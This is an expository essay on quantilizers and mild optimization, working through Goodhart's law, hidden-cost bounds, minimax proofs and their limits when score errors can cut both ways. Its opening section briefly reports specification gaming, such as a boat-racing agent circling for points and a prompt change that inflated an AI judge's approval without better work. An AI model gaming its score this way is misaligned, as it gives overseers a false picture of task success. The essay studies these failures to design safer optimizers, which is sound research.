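# Do worst-case cost bounds justify mild optimization?

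## Mild optimization and the problem of hidden costs

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without pushing it to the extreme. A mild optimizer looks for an action that scores well rather than the one that scores best. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, an AI safety research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes the aim as building systems that achieve their goals pretty well, with plans that are clever enough but not "maximally clever". The best-known formal proposal is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from, say, the best 1% of ordinary actions. It has a worst-case bound: if ordinary actions do little unnoticed harm on average, the quantilizer's expected unnoticed harm is at most a known multiple of theirs. Whether this bound is a good reason to optimize mildly depends on what one assumes about errors in the score and on what counts as a justification.

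### Why maximizing an imperfect score goes wrong

Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers, uses a paperclip factory to illustrate the problem. At ordinary levels of production, the number of paperclips is a fair guide to how useful the factory is to its owner. But a factory that made an extremely high number of them would probably be bad for the owner, because it would divert steel and money from other uses.

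This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, lists four mechanisms behind it. Sometimes the score is only a noisy measure, so a basketball team chosen for height alone will play worse than its height suggests. Sometimes the correlation was never causal, as with umbrellas and rain, where carrying an umbrella does not make it rain. Sometimes another agent games the score. The paperclip factory is an example of the fourth mechanism, extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes the choice outside the range where the correlation held. Weak optimization may not reveal this problem, because the score keeps working until the search is strong enough to leave that range.

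Small systems can already score well without doing what their designers intended. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, recounts how a program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that researchers evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that a change to a language model's prompt raised the rate at which an AI judge approved the model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision at identifying defects did not change.

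*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. A language model gives answer A 49% of the time, answer B 49% and answer C 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward correctly ranks A above B, the two answers the model usually gives, but it scores C highest, even though C is the worst. Always choosing the top-scoring answer therefore gives a quality of 0.4, compared with an average of about 0.74 from sampling the model.

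*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which simple or random behaviour is safe, but an agent that maximizes a fixed objective about outcomes tends to produce a catastrophe if it is capable enough. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount makes outcomes both safe and valuable. According to Taylor and Yudkowsky's agenda, many current AI systems optimize mildly only because they lack the resources to do more. That limit weakens as the systems improve, whereas designing an agent to optimize mildly would build the limit into how it chooses.

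### Proxy utility, hidden cost and the base distribution

Write U(a) for the score that the agent gives to an action a. This is the proxy utility, and it may leave out things that the agent's designers care about. Write V(a) for the value that the action really has for them. The hidden cost is the difference,

c(a) = U(a) − V(a),

the amount by which the proxy utility overrates the action. If the agent's task is to win money on the stock market, U is the money, and the hidden cost includes any market crash that the agent sets off on the way. A hidden cost that is the same for every action does no harm to the choice, because the ranking stays as it was, a point that Wahi makes about scores that are off by a constant. The danger lies in costs that sit on the very actions with the highest scores.

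Designers cannot list the hidden costs in advance. If they could, they would write them into U. But they may know that ordinary behaviour does little hidden damage on average. The base distribution, γ, is a reference distribution over actions that makes this precise. It might weight each action open to the agent by how likely a person is to take it. The assumption is that the average hidden cost under γ is at most some number k.

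This assumption is modest because it doesn't guarantee that any particular action is safe. *Embedded Agency* compares it to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely fine, but someone who picks by a faulty standard of quality may end up with only bad ones. Because the assumption is so modest, it also doesn't rule out rare actions with high hidden costs. An action that people take one time in a thousand can have a hidden cost of 1,000 and add only 1 to the average.

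### The quantilizer

Satisficing, an older approach to limiting optimization, accepts any action that meets a set threshold. But extreme actions can also meet the threshold. Taylor and colleagues imagine a clever system instructed to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physics allows, which would satisfy the instruction.

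A q-quantilizer closes this gap by specifying how the agent chooses among the good actions. The agent ranks all actions by proxy utility and, starting from the top, adds up their base probabilities until the total reaches q. If the last action would push the total past q, the agent keeps only the part of its probability that fits. It discards the remaining actions, divides the probabilities it kept by q so that they sum to one, and draws an action at random from the resulting distribution. An action's density ratio is its new probability divided by its base probability, and this ratio is never more than 1/q.

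Suppose a factory has ten production plans, each with a base probability of 0.1, and their proxy utilities run from 1 to 10. Plan 10, which runs the machines without maintenance, has a hidden cost of 10, and the other nine have none. The average hidden cost under the base distribution is then 1.

| q | Plans drawn | Average proxy utility | Expected hidden cost | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
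| 1 | all ten, equally | 5.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 to 10, equally | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 10 and 9 (40% each), 8 (20%) | 9.2 | 4 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 or less | 10 only | 10 | 10 | 0 |

At q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that the base distribution contains. Between these extremes, the proxy utility keeps rising as q falls, while the true value rises and then drops. The expected hidden cost in the first three rows is exactly 1/q times the base average, because the example puts the entire cost on the top-scoring plan. If plan 3 carried the cost instead, the 0.5-quantilizer's expected hidden cost would be zero. In the three-answer example, a 0.1-quantilizer gives C 20% of the time and A the rest. Its average quality is 0.80, which is higher than that of both the untouched model and the maximizer.

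Best-of-n sampling, which developers use with language models, is closely related to quantilization. The model produces n answers, and the system returns the one that a scorer ranks highest. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the same definition for any proposal distribution and reward. An answer can be returned only if it is among the n draws, so its probability grows at most n-fold, the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. But best-of-n has a softer cutoff. In the factory, best-of-2 picks plan 10 with probability 0.19, compared with 0.2 for the 0.5-quantilizer, and it picks plan 1 with probability 0.01, when both draws land on it.

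The other relative is maximization with a KL penalty, which penalizes the agent for departing from the base distribution γ. The KL divergence of a policy μ from γ is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the actions that μ picks. The agent maximizes its expected proxy utility minus (1/β) × KL(μ‖γ), so a larger β weakens the penalty. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses this objective, with the true reward in place of the proxy, to measure how good a trained model is. The solution multiplies each action's base probability by exp(βU) and rescales. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on a reward learned from people's judgements, the penalty is used to keep the model where the reward is accurate enough, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains. The penalty sets no fixed cap on the density ratio, which rises with the score. At β = 0.5,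 for example, the factory agent picks plan 10 about 40% of the time. The two relatives are connected, since a randomized version of best-of-n approaches the KL-penalized solution as n grows, as *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows.

### Origin of the idea

Taylor first posted about quantilizers on 28 September 2015, according to *Quantilization*, a topic page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place. Her second post, on 9 January 2016, recast them as a way around Goodhart's law. Her paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", followed at the AI, Ethics, and Society workshop of the 2016 AAAI conference. *New paper*, the announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor was a research fellow, gives two numerical examples of the main result. The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer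 is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times.

MIRI's announcement also answers the objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work. A quantilizer will tend not to do this if such delegation is very rare in the base distribution. But the announcement warns that the design depends strongly on the choice of γ and behaves poorly in repeated games, and LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than something to build.

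### What would count as a justification

According to Taylor and colleagues, "certain adversarial assumptions" can justify quantilization. Quantilizing is the optimal strategy if the unknown cost function is the worst one that still keeps the cost of the average action low. "Justify" can mean at least four things here, and an argument that justifies quantilization in one sense does not thereby justify it in the others.

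Justifying mild optimization can mean proving a theorem whose conclusion holds if its premises do. Checking the theorem takes only mathematics, but the theorem gives nobody a reason to act until someone shows that its premises hold in the case at hand.

Justifying the quantilizer can mean proving that it behaves exactly as if it had some recognizable rational preference. Such a proof is called a representation. The natural candidate for the preference is the maxmin rule, under which an agent considers every hidden-cost function it cannot rule out and chooses the policy whose worst expected result is best. Economists use this rule to model ambiguity aversion, the preference for known over unknown probabilities. A representation makes the behaviour intelligible but does not show that an agent should behave that way, just as proving that a gambler acts as if he loved risk does not show that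 he should gamble.

Deriving a choice rule from axioms requires more. The rule has to follow from conditions on preference that one has independent reason to accept, for example that an option which does at least as well as another whatever happens should not rank below it. Marzena Rostek's *Quantile Maximization* derives a rule in this way, starting from preferences over options with uncertain outcomes. Despite the similar name, her rule differs from quantilization. It ranks each option by a fixed quantile of its possible outcomes, such as the median, whereas a quantilizer randomizes over the top part of a base distribution. Her axioms therefore don't support quantilization, but they show what such support would have to look like.

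Mild optimization can also be justified as an engineering safeguard. *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* describes robustness as tolerance to errors, models those errors as an adversary with some power to trip the agent up, and takes quantilization as its example. It argues that the obvious alternative, putting probabilities on the possible utility functions and maximizing the expected result, only moves the problem back a step, because the uncertainty must then be specified correctly. An engineer can overbuild a bridge without expecting the heaviest possible load, but she needs to know how much load the bridge will bear and whether the extra steel is worth its price.

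### The argument in four premises

The worst-case case for quantilization rests on these premises:

1. Hidden errors only hurt. The proxy utility may overrate an action but never underrates it, so c(a) is never negative.
2. The base distribution has low average hidden cost, at most k.
3. That limit still holds once the new policy is in use.
4. The worst case is the right thing to guard against.

Premise 1 is about the direction of the score's errors. *When to use quantilization*, a post by Ryan Carey, describes it as the case where actions can be much worse than expected but not much better. This premise is easy to violate. In the three-answer example, the reward underrates answer A by 0.28, if reward and quality are on the same scale. Premise 2 makes it harder for a quantilizer to be useful, because γ has to be safe to sample from and still have actions in its top 1% that are likely to solve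 the task. Taylor and colleagues call this the main problem with quantilizers. Premise 3 fails when the world reacts to the agent, as when spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter.

Given the first three premises, the expected hidden cost of a q-quantilizer is at most k/q. The proof is short and uses the cap on the density ratio. It doesn't use premise 4, which matters only when someone has to choose a policy. A person could accept the bound and still reject the quantilizer, because the bound is tight only when the hidden cost falls on plan 10, where it does the most damage, and she may have good reason to think it falls on plan 3.

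## How a worst-case bound singles out quantilization

The bound k/q follows almost immediately from the cap on the density ratio. Showing that a quantilizer is also the best policy takes two more steps. The first is to find the most harm the hidden cost could do under each policy, and the second is to find the policy that scores best after subtracting that harm. Both results assume that c is never negative and averages at most k under γ, and that neither c nor γ depends on what the agent does.

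### The worst cost for a given policy

Let p(a) be the probability that a policy gives to action a, and let r(a) = p(a)/γ(a) be the density ratio. Write E_p[c] for the average hidden cost over the actions that p picks. Then

E_p[c] = Σ p(a) c(a) = Σ γ(a) r(a) c(a).

Let R be the policy's largest density ratio. Because c is never negative, putting R in place of every r(a) can only raise the sum, so

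E_p[c] ≤ R × Σ γ(a) c(a) ≤ R × k.

A q-quantilizer has R ≤ 1/q, so its expected hidden cost is at most k/q.

The limit R × k is also exact, because some permitted cost function reaches it. One unit of hidden cost on action a raises the average cost under γ by γ(a) and the policy's expected cost by p(a). The policy's expected cost therefore rises by r(a) = p(a)/γ(a) for each unit of average cost under γ, and the worst case puts all the hidden cost on the action a* with the largest ratio, R. That action gets a cost of k/γ(a*), and all the others get zero. The average cost under γ is then k, and the policy's expected cost is p(a*) × k/γ(a*) = R × k.

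In the paperclip factory, with its ten equally likely plans and k = 1, the 0.5-quantilizer has a ratio of 2 on each of plans 6 to 10. If the adversary puts a cost of 10 on any one of those plans, the expected damage is 2.

If a policy picks an action that the base distribution never picks, its worst-case expected cost has no limit, because the adversary can assign that action any cost without raising the base distribution's expected cost. Carey includes this case in his statement of Taylor's theorem and notes that when the actions form a continuum, every action has a base probability of zero, so an agent that settles on one action has no guarantee. This includes agents that pick the action with the best weighted sum of proxy reward and closeness to human demonstrations, because even with the imitation term they put all their probability on one action.

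The bound depends on the probabilities of actions, not on the number of actions. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory forum post, worries that a very capable system could produce thousands of trivial variations of one effective but dangerous action that crowd out everything else at the top of the ranking. That would be a problem for an agent that counted all actions equally, but a quantilizer weights them by γ. If the variations of plan 10 have a combined base probability of 0.1, the 0.5-quantilizer picks one of them with probability 0.2, however many there are.

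### The best policy under the cap

Taylor's first post, whose title LessWrong lists as "Quantilizers maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint", begins with a requirement that doesn't mention k. For every non-negative cost function c, the policy's expected cost must be at most 1/q times that of the base distribution:

E_p[c] ≤ (1/q) × E_γ[c].

This requirement is equivalent to the cap p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q on every action. The calculation above shows that the cap is enough. It is also necessary. Suppose a policy p exceeds the cap on some action a*, and take the cost function that is 1/γ(a*) on a* and zero elsewhere. Its average is 1 under γ but p(a*)/γ(a*) under p, which is more than 1/q, so p violates the requirement.

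Among the policies that respect the cap, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility, and apart from ties in proxy utility, no other policy does as well. The cap limits the probability of each action a to γ(a)/q. These limits add up to 1/q, while the policy's probabilities must add up to 1. If a policy gives some probability to one action while an action with higher proxy utility is still below its limit, moving a little probability from the first to the second raises the expected proxy utility without breaking the cap. The best policy therefore gives the action with the highest proxy utility as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probability runs out, perhaps before the last action reaches its limit. This is the definition of the q-quantilizer.

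Quantilizing is one of several ways to do no worse than N times the base distribution whatever the true goal is. The base distribution itself meets that standard, and so does best-of-n sampling, so another commenter's claim on the same introductory post that quantilizing is the only way is too strong. By the optimality theorem, quantilizing gets the most proxy utility of any policy that meets the standard. In the factory, best-of-2 has a largest density ratio of 1.9 and an average proxy utility of 7.15. A quantilizer with the same largest ratio gives each of plans 6 to 10 a probability of 0.19 and plan 5 the remaining 0.05, for an average of 7.85. The two policies have the same worst expected cost, and the quantilizer scores 0.7 higher.

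### The minimax game

So far the designer has picked q directly, as the largest multiple of ordinary cost that she will accept. If she also knows k, and knows it on the same scale as the proxy utility, she can let the problem determine q. The agent chooses p first, the adversary then chooses c, and the agent wants the best result it can be sure of:

choose p to maximize the minimum over c of E_p[U − c].

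The first calculation gives the inner minimum as E_p[U] − kR, where R is the policy's largest density ratio, so each unit of R lowers the guarantee by k. For any policy with a finite R, the quantilizer with q = 1/R has a largest ratio no higher than R and expected proxy utility at least as high as the policy's, so its guarantee is at least as good. Finding the best policy therefore only requires finding the best q.

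Carey states the same problem in terms of an unknown "implicit reward" equal to −c, and takes his base distribution from human demonstrations. He justifies the budget by arguing that a good teacher may leave things out of the stated reward but should show them by example, so the demonstrations should lose no more than k of the implicit reward on average.

Taylor's second post arrives at the game from Goodhart's law. The agent wants a high value of an unknown objective f but has only an estimate g. It knows that the average size of the error, |g − f|, is at most k under the base distribution. The error could go either way, but an adversary would never make f higher than g on any action, since this would use up some of the allowed error and help the agent. So in the worst case the hidden cost, g − f, is never negative. A limit on the average signed error would not ensure this, because underestimates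 for some actions could offset overestimates for others. Carey treats that case separately.

Taylor also lets the agent do nothing, which is worth zero. The agent chooses a probability of acting, and its guaranteed expected value is that probability times the guaranteed expected value of the policy it would follow. It should therefore always quantilize if the quantilizer's guarantee is positive and do nothing if it is negative. In the factory it would act, since the 0.5-quantilizer guarantees 8 − 2 = 6.

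Vanessa Kosoy, who extended quantilization to sequential decisions, describes the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. She scales the unknown cost so that its average under the base distribution is at most 1, then multiplies it by a number η, which plays the role of k. A natural choice for η is the average amount by which the proxy overrates actions under the base distribution, counting underrated actions as zero. The value of the game is then a lower bound on the policy's expected true utility, even if the proxy underrates some actions.

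Kosoy also connects the game to the version in which the designer sets a limit on cost. A policy lies on the Pareto frontier if no other policy has a higher expected proxy utility without also having a higher worst-case cost. Every solution of either problem lies on this frontier. Raising η moves the game's solution along the frontier towards a larger q and more cautious behaviour. A designer who can't put a number on η can still choose a point on the frontier, which shows the most proxy utility available at each level of worst-case cost.

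The adversary can also be limited by a penalty instead of a budget. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), the adversary may choose any distribution of rewards for a language model's answer, but it is penalized in proportion to the KL divergence from the distribution that the designer believes in. This lowers the value of answers whose reward is uncertain. If the penalty is one unit of reward per unit of divergence, an answer with even chances of a reward of 0 or 1 counts as about 0.38 instead of 0.5. This adversary acts on each answer separately, whereas Taylor's has a single budget to spread over all the actions.

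### Choosing q when k is known

Rank the actions from the highest proxy utility down, and let u(s) be the score reached after passing a fraction s of the base probability. The threshold of a q-quantilizer is u(q), the lowest score that it accepts. Its guaranteed value is the average score of the top fraction q minus the worst cost:

G(q) = (1/q) × [∫₀^q u(s) ds − k].

The formula has the shape of an average with a fixed charge. The agent adds up the scores in the top fraction, pays k once, and spreads the result over q. Raising q brings in actions with lower scores but also spreads the charge more thinly. As with a student's average mark, the guarantee rises when the next score is above the present average and falls when it is below. In symbols,

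G′(q) = [u(q) − G(q)] / q.

At the best q, provided it is less than 1, the two terms are equal:

G(q) = u(q).

The best quantilizer's guaranteed expected true value therefore equals its threshold, the lowest proxy score among the actions it might take.

The same condition has a second form that will be useful below. Multiplying G(q) = u(q) by q and rearranging gives

∫₀^q [u(s) − u(q)] ds = k.

The left side is the total amount by which the scores of accepted actions exceed the threshold, weighted by the actions' base probabilities. It starts at zero and grows as q rises, because raising q lowers the threshold. The guarantee rises until this excess reaches k and then falls, so it has a single peak, or a single flat top when scores come in steps. If the excess is still below k at q = 1, the guarantee peaks there, and the agent should imitate the base distribution.

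In the factory example, a range of q values is optimal. With k = 1, the guarantee is 0 if the agent keeps only plan 10, 4.5 with the top two plans, 5.67 with three, 6 with four or five, and 5.83 with six. The fifth plan, plan 6, has a score of 6, which equals the guarantee from the top four, so adding it makes no difference. Every q from 0.4 to 0.5 therefore gives the maximum guarantee of 6.

### A worked case

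Suppose now that there are very many actions and that their proxy utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base distribution. Let the average hidden cost be at most k = 0.005. The top fraction q consists of actions with scores between 1 − q and 1, so their average score is 1 − q/2. The guarantee is

G(q) = 1 − q/2 − 0.005/q.

Setting the derivative to zero gives q² = 2k = 0.01, so q = 0.1.

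| q | Average proxy utility | Worst expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.10 | 0.875 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.0005 |

The 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 0.90, which equals its threshold, as it should. Going from imitation to q = 0.1 raises the worst cost tenfold, but that cost starts so low that the gain in proxy utility is ten times the increase. At q = 0.01 the guarantee has fallen back to the level of imitation. As q shrinks further, the average proxy utility can barely rise, while the worst cost grows without limit.

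Three alternatives give weaker guarantees in this case. A forum question, *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, asks why the agent should keep the most extreme actions when it could sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles. Dropping the top 1% leaves 9% of the base probability, so the largest density ratio rises from 10 to 11.1 and the worst cost rises to about 0.056. The average score falls to 0.945, and the guarantee falls to about 0.889. Sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles, which a commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggested, keeps the ratio at 10 but lowers the average score to 0.90 and the guarantee to 0.85. Always taking the 99th-percentile action is much worse, because with 1,000 equally likely actions the adversary can put a cost of 5 on that one action.

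Excluding the top-ranked actions does not help because this adversary can move the cost to whichever actions the agent takes instead. Someone who believes that disasters are concentrated at the very top of the ranking is assuming more about c than its average, and may reach a different answer. As one reply to the forum question points out, a policy that excludes the top can be optimal if the proxy is known to become unreliable more quickly.

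For any k below 0.5, the best q is √(2k), and the guarantee is positive, at 1 − √(2k). At k = 0.5, the best q reaches 1 and the guarantee falls to zero. Above 0.5, even imitation can't guarantee a positive result, so Taylor's agent does nothing.

### The least favourable cost

So far, the agent has moved first. We can also ask which cost function the adversary should choose if he has to move first and the agent then picks its best reply.

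Loading the whole budget on one action is now a poor plan. In the factory, a cost of 10 on plan 10 holds the 0.5-quantilizer to 6, but an agent that knew about this cost would simply run plan 9 every time and get 9. To hold down an agent that can reply, the adversary has to take away the advantage of every attractive action at once. With t for the threshold of the best quantilizer, the cost function that does this is

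c*(a) = max(0, U(a) − t).

This least favourable cost removes the part of each score above t. The second form of the condition for the best q shows that the average cost under γ is k, the most the adversary is allowed. In the factory, t is 6, and plans 10, 9, 8 and 7 carry costs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each has a base probability of 0.1, so the average cost over all plans is 1. In the uniform case, t is 0.9, and the cost rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.9 to 0.1 at a score of 1. The average cost is 0.05 over the top tenth of actions, and so 0.005 over all actions.

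Subtracting the cost leaves U(a) − c*(a) = min(U(a), t), which is a satisficer's utility function. It rises with the proxy utility up to t = 0.9 and is flat above that. An agent that knew the cost was c* would have no reason to prefer one action above the threshold to another, and could get at most 0.9.

The quantilizer and c* together form a saddle point, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by moving alone. Checking this takes two steps:

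- Against c*, every policy gets an average of min(U, t), which is never more than t. The quantilizer gets exactly t, because every action it takes has a score of at least t. The agent therefore can't gain by switching.
- Against the quantilizer, no permitted cost function takes away more than k/q. In the uniform case this is 0.05. The cost c* takes away the average excess over the threshold, 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, so the adversary can't gain either.

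The saddle point gives a second proof that the quantilizer is optimal, without the buckets. No policy gets more than t against c*, so no policy can guarantee more than t, and the quantilizer guarantees t. The order of moves also doesn't matter, because the adversary can hold the agent to t even when moving first, and the agent can secure t even when moving first.

Only c* limits the agent to t. To do this, the adversary must assign a cost of at least U(a) − t to every action above the threshold, and c* uses the entire budget to assign these minimum costs.

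Although c* makes the agent's preferences satisficing, it doesn't explain why the agent should randomize. Against c*, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action also gets 0.9, and so does one that takes any other action above the threshold. The agent should randomize because the adversary could choose a different cost function. A quantilizer has the same density ratio, 10, on every action above the threshold, so a unit of budget does the same damage on any of them and the adversary gains nothing by moving it. If the agent put a little more weight on one action, the adversary would move the whole budget there.

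*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) proves a similar levelling result for a different adversary. Instead of a fixed budget, this adversary faces a penalty that grows exponentially with the cost he puts on each action. His best choice makes U(a) − c(a) the same for all actions. In the quantilizer's game, the adversary levels only the actions above the threshold, because he can't set negative costs to raise poor actions to the level of the rest and has no reason to use his budget on actions the agent already avoids.

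### What the theorem takes as given

The theorem ranks policies by their guarantees, not by how well they will do. In the uniform case, if the highest-scoring action has no hidden cost, an agent that always takes it gets 1, while the 0.1-quantilizer gets at most 0.95. The quantilizer still ranks higher because the other agent has no guarantee. The proof does not show how likely the bad cost functions are.

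Finding the best q also takes more information than running the quantilizer. For a fixed q, any change to the proxy utility that preserves the ranking of the actions leaves the quantilizer's behaviour unchanged. The best q, however, also depends on the size of the differences in utility. If someone doubles all the scores in the uniform case and keeps k at 0.005, the best q falls from 0.1 to about 0.07. The designer therefore has to measure hidden cost in the units of U, which means knowing how many paperclips or dollars an average day's unnoticed harm is worth. Taylor's first version of the theorem avoids this by having the designer choose the acceptable multiple 1/q directly, but it then gives no basis for choosing one multiple over another.

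In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant raise this difficulty by asking how anyone would estimate the expected error or select an acceptable level of risk. They describe the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. In the uniform case, suppose the designer believes that k is 0.005 and builds a 0.1-quantilizer. If the true average cost is 0.02, her guarantee is 0.75 instead of 0.90, and a 0.2-quantilizer would have guaranteed 0.80. If the true average cost is 0.1, her guarantee is −0.05, whereas a quantilizer with q of about 0.45 would have guaranteed 0.55. Her agent's average proxy utility is 0.95 whatever the true cost, so watching the score would not reveal the mistake.

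## Whether hidden errors can only make things worse

The results so far assume that the proxy utility never underrates an action, but real scores leave out benefits as well as harms. A factory's paperclip count leaves out both the steel a plan wastes and the training that staff have time to give apprentices when production is slow. A quantilizer that keeps only the fastest tenth of plans will stop this training, and the bound k/q does not cover that loss.

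Carey examines the assumption by changing it. In what he calls a robust reward problem, the true value of an action has two parts:

V(a) = U(a) + I(a).

The implicit reward I is the hidden cost with its sign reversed, so a positive I is a hidden benefit. The designer knows only that I averages at least −k over the human demonstrations. Carey asks which policy has the best guarantee over every I that meets this condition. The answer depends on how large the hidden cost or benefit of a single action can be.

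| Assumption about I | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits are at most b, harms have no limit | a quantilizer | average U − k/q − b(1 − q)/q |
| Harms are at most b, benefits have no limit | the maximizer or imitation | the larger of (highest U − b) and (average U under γ − k) |
| Neither has a limit | imitation | average U under γ − k |

### A ceiling on hidden benefits

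Suppose no action has a hidden benefit greater than b. (Carey calls this bound c, but c already stands for hidden cost here.) Taylor's theorem about non-negative costs is the case b = 0.

For larger b, imagine adding b to every score. The raised score never underrates an action, so the earlier bound applies to it. The ranking stays the same, and so does the quantilizer's behaviour. But the raised score may overrate ordinary actions by k + b on average, so it may overrate the quantilizer's actions by (k + b)/q. Subtracting this from the raised score gives a guarantee of

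average U + b − (k + b)/q = average U − k/q − b(1 − q)/q.

Allowing for hidden benefits worsens the bound by the last term. That term is zero at q = 1, because an imitator takes every action as often as the demonstrators do and so keeps all their hidden benefits.

At q = 0.1 and k = 0.005, the quantilizer's worst expected loss was 0.05 when hidden benefits were impossible. With b = 1, it is 0.05 + 9 = 9.05. For example, with ten equally likely actions, the adversary can give the top-scoring action a hidden harm of 9.05 and the other nine a hidden benefit of 1 each. The average of I under γ is then (9 − 9.05)/10 = −0.005, so the demonstrations are on average almost exactly as good as their scores. But the 0.1-quantilizer picks only the top action, so it incurs the full harm of 9.05.

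Much smaller ceilings also do damage. The guarantees below are for the earlier worked case, where scores run evenly from 0 to 1 and k is 0.005.

| Ceiling b on hidden benefits | Guarantee of the 0.1-quantilizer | Best q | Guarantee at the best q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| 0.045 | 0.495 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 0.495 or more | −3.56 or less | 1 | 0.495 |

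If hidden benefits can reach b = 0.045, less than a twentieth of the range of scores, the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees no more than imitation does. A designer who knew b could still get a better guarantee than imitation gives by choosing a larger q. Once b reaches 0.495, imitation has the best guarantee. Carey's result that some quantilizer has the best guarantee then holds only because imitation counts as a quantilizer with q = 1.

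The best q depends only on k + b, so a designer who has measured k to three decimal places but has only a vague idea of b knows very little about which q to use.

### A limit on hidden harm

Now suppose that no action has a hidden harm greater than b, while hidden benefits can be any size. The maximizer takes only the highest-scoring action, whose score is at most b too high, so it guarantees the highest score minus b. Imitation still guarantees the average score under γ, minus k.

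A quantilizer with q below 1 can't do better than the maximizer here. The adversary can put the full harm b on every action the quantilizer accepts and balance the average with a large benefit on an action it discards. The agent then loses b whichever accepted action it takes, so randomizing among them can only lower its expected score. In the uniform case with b = 0.2, the maximizer guarantees 0.80, the 0.1-quantilizer 0.75 and imitation 0.495. With b = 1, imitation still guarantees 0.495, while the maximizer guarantees 0 and the quantilizer −0.05.

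Mixing imitation with optimization doesn't help either. If a policy imitates half the time and optimizes half the time, the adversary can hold each half to its own guarantee, so the result lies between the two. Carey ends the proof by claiming that the mixture can't exceed either guarantee. The bound should be the larger of the two, which is enough for the theorem.

The size of the largest possible harm also matters when hidden benefits are impossible, as in Taylor's theorem. In the uniform case, the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 0.90, but the maximizer guarantees 0.92 if the designer knows that no action has a hidden cost above 0.08. So the argument for quantilizing requires both that errors can only hurt and that a single action can do harm that is large compared with what the agent gains by optimizing.

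### No limit in either direction

When harms and benefits are both unlimited, every policy except imitation loses its guarantee. A policy that differs from the base distribution must take some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. The adversary assigns a harm to the first action and a benefit to the second, sized to cancel under γ.

In the paperclip factory, suppose plan 10 has a hidden harm of 10,000 and plan 1 has a hidden benefit of 10,000. Each has a base probability of 0.1, so the average hidden cost is zero. The 0.5-quantilizer picks plan 10 with probability 0.2 and never picks plan 1, so its expected loss is 2,000. The adversary can multiply both numbers by a million, which raises the expected loss to 2 billion while the average stays at zero.

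Even a much more cautious policy has no guarantee. Suppose the agent imitates the base distribution except that it picks plan 10 with probability 0.101 and plan 1 with probability 0.099. It loses 20 in the first version and 20 million in the second. The same problem applies to any departure from imitation, however slight, so this result gives no reason to prefer small departures to large ones.

### Net error and absolute error

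Taylor's quantilizer keeps its guarantee when hidden errors can be harmful or beneficial, because she limits their average absolute size. Carey limits only the net error, so a hidden benefit from one action allows an equal hidden harm from another.

Let H be the average hidden harm under γ, counting benefits as zero, and let B be the average hidden benefit, counting harms as zero. Taylor assumes that H + B is at most k, so H is at most k. Carey assumes only that H − B is at most k, so H can be as large as k + B. In the example with ten actions, B is 0.9 and H is 0.905. Dividing H by q gives the loss of 9.05.

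The proof of the cost bound only requires a limit on H. The quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most H/q, and hidden benefits can only improve the result. A designer can therefore drop the assumption that errors only hurt, as long as her estimate of k counts every harm in full. Kosoy's suggestion for η does this by counting underrated actions as zero.

The choice of measure can matter a lot. In the earlier example of a language model with three possible answers, the reward is too low by 0.28 and 0.12 for the two common answers and too high by 0.24 for the rare one.

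| What the designer knows about the error under γ | Value | Worst expected loss of the 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm alone (H) | 0.0048 | 0.048 |
| Absolute error (H + B) | 0.2008 | 2.008 |
| Net error (H − B), with benefits of at most 0.28 | −0.1912 | 0.608 |
| Net error (H − B), with no limit on benefits | −0.1912 | no limit |

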